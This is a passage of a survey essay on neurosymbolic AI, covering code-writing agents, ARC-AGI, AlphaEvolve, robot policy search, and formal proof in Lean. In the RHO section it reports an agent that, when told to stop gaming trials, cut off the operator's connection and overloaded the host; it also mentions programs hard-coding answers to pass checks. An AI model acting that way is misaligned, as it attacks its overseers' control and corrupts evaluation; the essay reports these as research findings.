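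Sometimes the network runs part of the program as well as writing it. A program that counts sarcastic reviews, for example, must decide whether each review is sarcastic, which an ordinary interpreter cannot do. In Chain of Code, one of the methods in the survey, a language model simulates the steps that the interpreter cannot run.

### Programs that an agent keeps

An agent can also act by writing code. If it updates 50 customer records one tool call at a time, the network has to keep track of which records remain, but the interpreter does this if the agent writes a loop.

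*Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has the agent keep its program for later tasks. One example is the question "was 1995 30 years ago", which a Google AI feature had trouble with. After Google's fixes, the feature still struggled with similar questions about other years. A function of two variables answers all such questions by subtracting the given year from the current one and comparing the result with the given number. This is the kind of operation over variables that Marcus described in 2001, except that a network can write it.

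A model may write a program that takes a year as input but always returns the answer for 1995. To catch this, the ABCAgent system has the model invent variants of the task and runs the program on them. It rejects the program if the output doesn't change as it should.

Qi and colleagues compared ABCAgent, which stores programs for reuse, with Claude Code, which used the same model but did not store programs. One test contained 100 school word problems, each with 50 different sets of names and numbers. ABCAgent solved 98.3 percent and Claude Code 97.3 percent. ABCAgent handled 92.6 percent of the problems by putting new values into an existing program, which cut the cost to about a seventh. On a telecom customer service test that counted a task as solved only if all four attempts succeeded, ABCAgent scored 71.9 percent and Claude Code 47.4 percent.

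ABCAgent did worse on a set of tasks in office web software. It solved 62.4 percent and cost more than twice as much as Claude Code, which solved 84.9 percent. Writing a general program probably isn't worthwhile when the next task is unlikely to have the same structure. Claude Code can also write programs, so the comparison measures the value of keeping them, not of code itself.

### Chollet's case for program synthesis

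François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, has long argued that AI should solve unfamiliar problems by constructing programs. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The rule is different in each puzzle, so neither a fixed set of rules nor practice on the same rule is enough.

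Program synthesis is the search for a program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. The search is hard because there are so many candidates. With 100 basic operations, such as rotating a shape or changing its colour, there are 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible five-step programs. If a network could narrow each step to five likely operations, only 3,125 programs would remain.

Knoop and Chollet (2024) recommended this combination in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* describes the distinction behind it, between two kinds of abstraction. One is recognising things as similar by measurable features, which deep learning does well. The other is finding the same structure in things that look different, which depends on rules. In a combined system, learned intuition would suggest which programs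 to try, and running them would show which ones work.

In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet wrote that deep learning alone was not enough. Chollet partly changed his view after OpenAI announced o3 that December. He had thought that language models knew many useful operations but could not recombine them into a new program for a new task, and he now said that OpenAI's reasoning models could. In a passage quoted in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he speculated that o3 works by "natural language program search and execution within token space". On this account, a chain of thought is a kind of program that the network itself executes, but unlike with an interpreter, nothing guarantees that each step follows the rules.

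Chollet still wants a different foundation for AI. Ndea, the company he founded with Mike Knoop, said in April 2026 that it was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", called Symbolic Descent. Summify's *François Chollet*, an interview summary, reports that he sees program synthesis as a more efficient path than scaling language models, and that agents trained with reinforcement learning have saturated ARC-AGI-2. So he now criticizes language models more for their inefficiency than for what they can't do. High scores are weaker evidence against this criticism than against his earlier one, because a system can score well and still use far more data and computation than it needs.

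### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses a language model to guide a search through programs:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores results.
2. A language model receives some earlier programs with their scores and proposes changes to the code.
3. A computer runs the changed program, and the scoring program measures how well it did.
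4. The system stores the promising programs, including some that differ from the current best, and returns to step 2.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications of individual numbers, and it works for complex numbers. The schoolbook method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49. When AlphaEvolve's method is applied repeatedly to larger n×n matrices, the number of multiplications grows roughly as n^2.793, compared with n^2.807 for Strassen's method.

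The search behind this result was partly numerical. AlphaEvolve improved a program that uses gradient descent to find multiplication methods, adjusting numbers in small steps much as training adjusts a network's weights. The program then rounded the numbers to get an exact method. So a network wrote symbolic code, which used a technique for training neural networks to find an algebraic formula that anyone can check.

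AlphaEvolve divides the work in the same way as Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo, except that its checker gives a score instead of only accepting or rejecting. It also has the same limitation, which is that someone has to write a checker that measures the right thing.

The method can work without a formal programming language. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, Berman describes setting a record on ARC-AGI by evolving English instructions instead of Python programs. Grok 4 wrote 30 candidate instructions for a puzzle. If none solved all the examples, the system revised each of the five best, then combined ideas from the best ones into five new ones, for at most 40 in all. Some visual rules may be easier to state in English than in Python. Berman's result is evidence that proposing and testing candidates in a cycle can work well even when a network carries out the instructions.

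### Robot policies and harnesses

Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026), in *RHO*, use a similar search to produce robot policies, the programs that determine what a robot does in each situation. A coding agent edits a whole collection of files, tries its changes in a simulated environment and reads the error messages. The system accepts the new version if it earns a higher total reward than its parent on the same small sample of tasks:

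Σ s(new version, task) > Σ s(parent, task)

It keeps versions that are best at at least one task, even if they are poor overall, because a later edit may turn them into good general policies. At the end it selects the version with the highest average reward. Neural networks still locate objects and propose grasps, but no language model rewrites the code while the robot is working.

The selected policy succeeded in 70.0 percent of 700 trials on seven tasks. CaP-Agent0, which can call language models up to 66 times in a trial, had scored 68.3 percent. It scored 24 percent when it had to write its program once without corrections. RHO's policy was much better at passing an object between two arms, succeeding 86 times out of 100 compared with 20 for CaP-Agent0, but it was worse on the other six tasks together, at 67 percent compared with 76.

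On a second set of tasks, which changed the objects' positions or the instructions, RHO's policy succeeded 45.0 percent of the time. π0.5, a learned model in the same family as the π0 that struggled with Tower of Hanoi, averaged 12.8 percent. RHO's policy was developed only on the unchanged tasks, so its rules carried over to some new situations. All the trials were in simulation.

The successful policies contained rules that nobody had specified. One rule was to accept a grasp only if the arm could reach both the grasping position and the position after lifting. Elmaaroufi and colleagues describe such mechanisms as "discovered rather than designed". When they required Qwen3.6-27B to write its policy as a finite state machine, a standard form of robot program, the policy succeeded 18.1 percent of the time, compared with 35.0 percent when they required no particular form.

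RHO can improve a harness in the same way. It rewrote the prompts, tools and control code for a robot that a language model controls directly, and success on the harder tasks rose from 23.5 to 44.3 percent. The robot also needed 27 percent fewer tool calls. The editing agent asked the controlling model to retry after a failure when only one file could be edited, but moved the retries into ordinary code once it could edit everything. Developers of coding agents have made similar changes by hand. AutoHarness, another system in Fu and colleagues' survey, generates code that blocks invalid actions before a model can carry them out.

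An agent that writes code can also attack the system that scores it. In a preliminary run, Elmaaroufi and colleagues told an agent to stop writing solutions that worked only for particular trials. The agent responded by cutting off the operator's connection and overloading the host computer. The researchers therefore isolated later agents from the scoring system.

Related methods differ in how much they do in code. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) notes that RHO's policies still get the state of the world from neural networks outside the code, and proposes programs that keep a record of the state themselves. As with RHO, coding agents write the programs beforehand, and the robot runs them without a language model.

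### World models as programs

A model can also write a simulator of its surroundings. *Code World Model* (2026) describes earlier work on games, where functions in the simulator specify the legal actions, what each action changes, what the player sees, and when the game ends. A planning program can then try moves in the simulator before making them in the game. Such a simulator is close to the explicit record that Marcus asked for in 2020, though he expected engineers to build much of that record.

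Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much such a simulator helps on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. All the agents could run Python. One had to keep only a written description of the game, while a second also had to maintain a working simulator. A third received regular prompts to simplify its simulator, for instance by replacing special cases with shared rules. A fourth also received programs that replayed its past moves in the simulator and reported any difference from what had actually happened. The scores combine the levels completed with the number of actions used, compared with people:

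| Model and reasoning effort | Written description | Simulator | With simplification | With simplification and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a simulator lowered the score in three of the four settings. Adding the checks gave the best score in all four, though it cost more and the margin was sometimes small. Using a better model with more reasoning made a larger difference than any of these requirements, raising the score with a written description from 34.2 to 72.5. Each agent played each game only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

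In a later test at maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level using only a written description, with 41 percent fewer actions than the human baseline. The checks still helped it at lower effort. These results suggest that strong models need less direction about how to represent a problem, which fits Brown's view of harnesses. But even the agents with written descriptions could write short programs at any time, so the results do not show that models can do without code.

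Some models now produce symbolic descriptions without being told to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules in its own compact shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" and says the key unknown is how robust the ability is. The network still has to apply such rules itself unless the model turns them into code.

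### ARC-AGI-2 with and without a network

ARC-AGI-2 allows a rough comparison between these systems and AlexNot, a program with no neural network that Case and Danger present in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. AlexNot searches for programs that explain a puzzle's examples. It favors short programs that make few errors, because a program that merely listed the example grids would be long and would not apply to a new grid. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on ideas such as movement and counting, guide the search, as a neural network does in Chollet's proposal.

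| System | Score | Test set | Cost or hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public evaluation set | 30 seconds on a CPU, or $0.000035 per puzzle |
| NVARC, the 2025 contest winner | 24.03% | Private set | About $0.20 per puzzle |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | 31.53% | Kaggle leaderboard | Contest hardware |
| Frieder's coding agents | 87.22% | Kaggle leaderboard | Four L4 GPUs for twelve hours |
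| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | ARC Prize's test of commercial models | OpenAI's servers |

NVARC's score comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and its cost comes from ARC Prize. NVARC is a neural system that continues training on the puzzles it has to solve. It scored 24.03 percent on a different set of puzzles from the one used for the combined score, so the 7.5-point difference does not exactly measure what AlexNot added. AlexNot's own score is on public puzzles, which makes it hard to compare with scores on hidden ones.

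Costs differ even more than scores. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $40 per million output tokens. If Astra wrote 10,000 tokens for a puzzle, the output alone would cost 40 cents, more than 11,000 times as much as AlexNot. Contest entries must run on limited hardware without internet access, while Astra runs in OpenAI's data centres. Astra's score of 95.8 percent comes from ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quoted.

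*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the system most relevant to this comparison. Several copies of an open language model write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step reviews and revises their answers. The system scores almost three times as high as AlexNot and NVARC together, within the contest's hardware limits. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices rather than to one component. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams exceeded 85 percent on the private set and that the best reached 91.25 percent.

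Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that symbolic search can solve some unfamiliar problems very cheaply and with reasoning that people can read. They do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. The scores support their limited claim about symbolic search, but also suggest that hand-written detectors are a poor substitute for a trained network when the aim is to solve as many puzzles as possible.

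### Who gets the credit

Supporters of neurosymbolic AI can argue that a program is symbolic no matter who or what wrote it. Python applies exact operations to variables whether a programmer or a network wrote the code, just as a person who learned long division at school still follows a rule when dividing. RHO is a strong example for this argument because its finished policies control a robot without a language model.

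Those who credit learning can reply that Sutton's essay opposed rules that people build in, not rules that a system discovers. By that standard, the grasping rules that RHO wrote for itself are a success for learning, and so is Qwen's better performance when it could choose the form of its program. This reply is weaker because the models learned to program from code that people wrote, and Sutton criticises language models for that kind of dependence.

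Researchers who think that networks form their own symbols can add that a model must track which number belongs to which quantity before it can write the pencil program. That fits McCoy and colleagues' findings about roles and fillers. But a correct program, like a correct past-tense verb, is weak evidence about how the network produced it.

Part of the disagreement disappears once one asks what changes as a system improves. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) writes a robot policy as

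π_(θ,φ), where φ = (L, C, P)

Here θ stands for the language model's weights, L for a collection of tools, C for their code, and P for the guidance on using them. The system improves by changing φ while θ stays fixed, so it stores what it learns in code and text rather than in the weights.

RHO's results allow a rough comparison of the two contributions. With GPT-5.5, one session of writing code produced a policy that succeeded 30 percent of the time, and 200 rounds of revision and selection raised this to 70 percent without changing the weights. With the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Revision and selection more than doubled the success rate with both models, and the stronger model's final policy succeeded twice as often as the weaker model's. The comparison is inexact because the two models ran in different coding agents.

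## Mathematics with and without formal proof

Learned and symbolic contributions are easier to tell apart in mathematics than in robotics, because researchers have tried to solve similar problems with symbolic programs alone, with neural networks attached to an exact checker, and with language models that write proofs in English. Many of the tests come from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven points each.

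### AlphaGeometry

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, joins a language model to a deduction engine, a program that applies hand-written rules of geometry to a list of facts. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how the two take turns:

1. The engine applies its rules until it can derive nothing new.
2. If the goal is among the facts it has derived, the proof is finished.
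3. Otherwise, the language model suggests an extra point to add to the diagram.
4. The engine adds the facts that define this point and returns to step 1.

Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine has a rule that two triangles with matching sides have matching angles, but the diagram contains only one triangle, so the engine gets stuck. The language model adds D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have matching sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC, and they share AD. The engine applies its rule to them and derives that the angles at B and C are equal. It could not have added D itself, because its rules only relate objects that are already in the diagram.

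AlphaGeometry solved 24 of a standard set of 30 olympiad problems from 2000 to 2022. In Google DeepMind's own tests, its engine solved 14 without the language model. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) raises doubt about how much of this improvement required a neural network. A system without one solved 25 of the 30 by adding points at random, and reached gold-medal level with hand-written rules that favour points such as midpoints and reflections. On these problems, the extra points were essential, but a neural network did not have to choose them. Sutton could also cite part of this result in support of his view, since trying many random points is a form of search.

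A second version, AlphaGeometry2, solved 84 percent of the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54 percent for the first. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the share of problems the system's formal language could express rose from 66 to 88 percent. The success rate on those problems rose less, from about 82 to 95 percent. More than half of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the more expressive formal language, although the language model and the search also got better.

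### AlphaProof

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean. A Lean proof is a series of steps that change what is left to prove. To prove that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, for example:

1. Write a as 2k and b as 2m. It remains to show that 2k + 2m is twice some whole number.
2. Offer k + m as that number. It remains to show that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).
3. Call a built-in procedure for simple equations. Nothing remains, and Lean accepts the proof.

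If step 2 had used k − m, Lean would have allowed it, but step 3 would then have failed. A prover therefore needs to find steps that are promising as well as legal. In AlphaProof, a network suggests steps and estimates how close each resulting goal is to a proof. A search program tries the best suggestions, and Lean carries them out.

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof's full method. AlphaProof trained on millions of formal problems, most of which a language model had translated from ordinary mathematics. When Lean accepted a proof, training made the steps in it more likely. A mistranslated problem could still be useful for training, because Lean checks a proof against the formal statement, not the original. For the hardest contest problems, AlphaProof also generated variations of each problem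 and trained on them.

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry2 together solved four of the six problems, which Google DeepMind (2024) called the first performance at silver-medal standard. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Neither solved the two combinatorics problems. People had translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

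### The 2025 olympiad

A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each entered a language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English. Each model solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold. Neither used Lean or any other proof checker during the contest. The olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's.

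Many people read this as a defeat for symbolic methods. Google DeepMind had replaced two specialised systems with a general language model and got a better result. Nobody had to translate the problems, and the five solutions included one in geometry, where a deduction engine had seemed most useful. This resembles Sutton's account of chess and Go, in which methods with built-in knowledge lead early and a general method then overtakes them.

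The result shows that a model can reach gold level without a checker at hand, but not that checkers had stopped being useful. Aristotle, Harmonic's Lean-based theorem prover, also reached gold level on the 2025 problems. That December, another Lean-based system, AxiomProver, solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, during the competition, according to Lean FRO, which develops Lean. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also published little about how they had trained their models, so exact checkers may have supplied some of the rewards used in training.

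### From contest problems to open ones

Both approaches moved on to research problems in 2026. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Chaudhuri (2026) reports on agents that search for proofs in Lean. The best one solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and having Lean check it solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones.

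Also in May, an OpenAI reasoning model found a counterexample to an 80-year-old conjecture of Erdős in discrete geometry. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* cites the computer scientist Cal Newport's description of the model as one that works by thinking out loud at great length. A formalisation expert quoted by skybrian-links says that Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete Lean version of the result on 26 June, after guiding a newer model through the work.

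Proofs that models wrote in English were still often wrong at that point. In June, the best model got six or seven of ten research questions right on a test called First Proof, as Howlett (2026) reported in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. But in August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. According to the company's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people used it to write them up, and it then formalised them.

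The Navier–Stokes proof of September followed the same order on a much larger scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open question was whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a group of about 10,000 agents that proved it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the groups' most useful insights and pass them on.

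The agents found their proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion tokens. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write a version that Lean accepted. OpenAI says that during the search the agents had a stored copy of the internet and could run code. They could have used code for calculations or even to run Lean, so the search may have had symbolic help. But they found the argument before a complete formal proof of it existed.

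### The release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts about 372 open problems. The company said nearly all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

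Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that outsiders could not tell whether the model wrote each proof in one go and Lean checked it afterwards, or whether the model went back and forth with Lean. The use of a single prompt does not settle this, because an agent can call a checker many times in three hours without another prompt. Marcus also wrote that the failure rate was unknown, but the release did include the number of problems attempted. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put that number at about 4,000, with full solutions to 63 percent of the 372, so the model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems it tried. They also found that OpenAI had published its prompts for only ten of the results.

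In most cases, the model probably reasoned in words and formalisation came afterwards, as with Navier–Stokes. The best evidence is that only about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with any Lean code, by the count in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London. If the model had needed Lean to find its arguments, most of the manuscripts should have come with at least partial Lean proofs. OpenAI said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

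A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* explains that one sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. None of the withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, and a complete formal proof would have exposed the error. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, expects people to find more errors.

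An error in one result can affect others that depend on it. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in rational numbers. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either would leave it incomplete.

### What a Lean proof establishes

A Lean proof guarantees only the formal statement, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor stress in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. Buzzard gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. A careless version says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3,

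aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it. Adding a condition that no numbers can meet would be a more dangerous mistake, because the theorem would then be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof that doesn't establish Fermat's theorem.

Some formal statements are easy to check. One of October's main results is that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The argument takes 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library. The company Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, but Xena estimates that a reader would have to check about 5,600 lines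 of definitions just to confirm that the statement is right.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 results from October that had Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. The checker can also have faults, and Lean's developers found one in 2026 that could have let a false proof through.

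### Four uses of a proof checker

Researchers can use a proof checker to guide the search for a proof, reward a model during training, check the finished proof, or convince readers that it is correct. People who argue over whether mathematics vindicates symbolic AI often have different uses of the checker in mind.

| | Guides the search | Rewards training | Checks the result | Persuades readers |
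|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Yes, the engine derives the steps | No, but a symbolic program generated the training examples | Yes | Partly, since people can also read the steps |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chaudhuri's Lean agents | Yes | Not disclosed | Yes | Yes |
| Gold-level English models of 2025 | No | Not disclosed | No, people did | No |
| Navier–Stokes agents | Apparently not | Not disclosed | Yes, with a second model | Yes |
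| October manuscripts | Unclear, probably seldom | Not disclosed | Fewer than half | Where there is Lean code |

The first use supports the neurosymbolic view most strongly, because the symbolic program helps find the proof. AlphaGeometry could not work without its engine, and AlphaProof could not search without Lean carrying out its steps, so Marcus's argument about these systems still holds. But the most striking results since came from models that appear to have found their mathematical arguments mainly in English, which counts against the claim that discovery needs an exact program at every step.

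Rewards in training support a weaker claim because the model, like R1, may owe some of its skill to exact rules and then work without them. Developers have mostly not said how much their latest mathematical models depended on Lean in training. If they did, the evidence for this use of Lean could become much stronger or weaker.

Checking the finished result best fits Kambhampati's call for guaranteed answers, and the withdrawn manuscripts show why he wants them. But checking also involves searching, because to write a formal proof the model has to keep trying until Lean reports no errors. GPT-6 Astra presumably spent much of its 17 hours this way. If the process exposes a gap, the model has to find new mathematics to fill it.

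Formal checking is also becoming fast enough to use during the search for a proof. Xena's *FLT* (2026) describes how an Anthropic model formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, using an exposition from 1995. The work took a swarm of agents 11 days and produced 13 million lines of code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by November it took 30 hours. If a model can formalise an intermediate result in minutes, it can check whether the result is true before building on it, so formal checking can guide the search as well as verify the finished proof.

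Formal verification can help persuade people to accept a proof, but this has no bearing on how the system found it. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean version gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes result on the day it was announced. *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) describes how Dan Abramov, a programmer who calls himself a "math noob", spent a month of free time getting AI models to prove the 50-year-old conjecture in Lean. He could not vouch for the argument himself, so he relied on Lean and on a few knowledgeable people who read the formal statement.

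A proof can be convincing without explaining anything. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) argues for keeping human understanding central, partly because he expects that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the October papers once they understood them. Lean cannot supply that understanding. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), a group of mathematicians and Lean experts, support a large formalisation effort but fear that a rushed one would do lasting damage.

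### Fields with no exact checker

Marcus wrote that OpenAI's new model might be a real step towards general intelligence or "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". The answer depends partly on what a checker adds. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

or about 87 percent for 100 attempts. With Lean, a program can pick out a correct proof automatically, provided the model writes its attempts in Lean. Without it, somebody has to read 100 attempts, most of them wrong and some of them convincing. In a field with no checker, a model therefore has to be right far more often to be equally useful.

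The English proofs of 2025 and 2026 are evidence that models can become that reliable, at least in mathematics. After the 2025 olympiad, Noam Brown said that OpenAI had developed new techniques for tasks whose results are hard to verify. A proof several pages long is hard to verify when no program can check it. If those techniques work on proofs in English, they might also work on legal arguments or historical research. The olympiad result would then be better evidence of general progress than AlphaProof's, because AlphaProof's training requires a formal language for the subject.

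Exact proof is easiest to extend to software. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. Compression suits proof because its purpose is easy to state exactly: decompressing a compressed file should give back the original. What makes a website easy to use is much harder to state exactly.

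In most other fields, the main difficulty is stating the claim. Whether a drug is safe enough for elderly patients depends on data about those patients and on which risks are acceptable. A checker could confirm that a recommendation follows from its assumptions, but doctors who disagree about the drug would mostly be disagreeing about those assumptions. Buzzard's careless version of Fermat's theorem shows that a formal statement can be wrong even in a subject with exact definitions.

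Mathematics without Lean is also a poor guide to these fields. Experts who read an English proof carefully usually come to agree on whether it works, so a model can learn from unusually dependable judgments even without a formal checker. In medicine or law, experts often disagree about whether a model's answers are right, and a model trained on their verdicts could learn to sound convincing without becoming more accurate.
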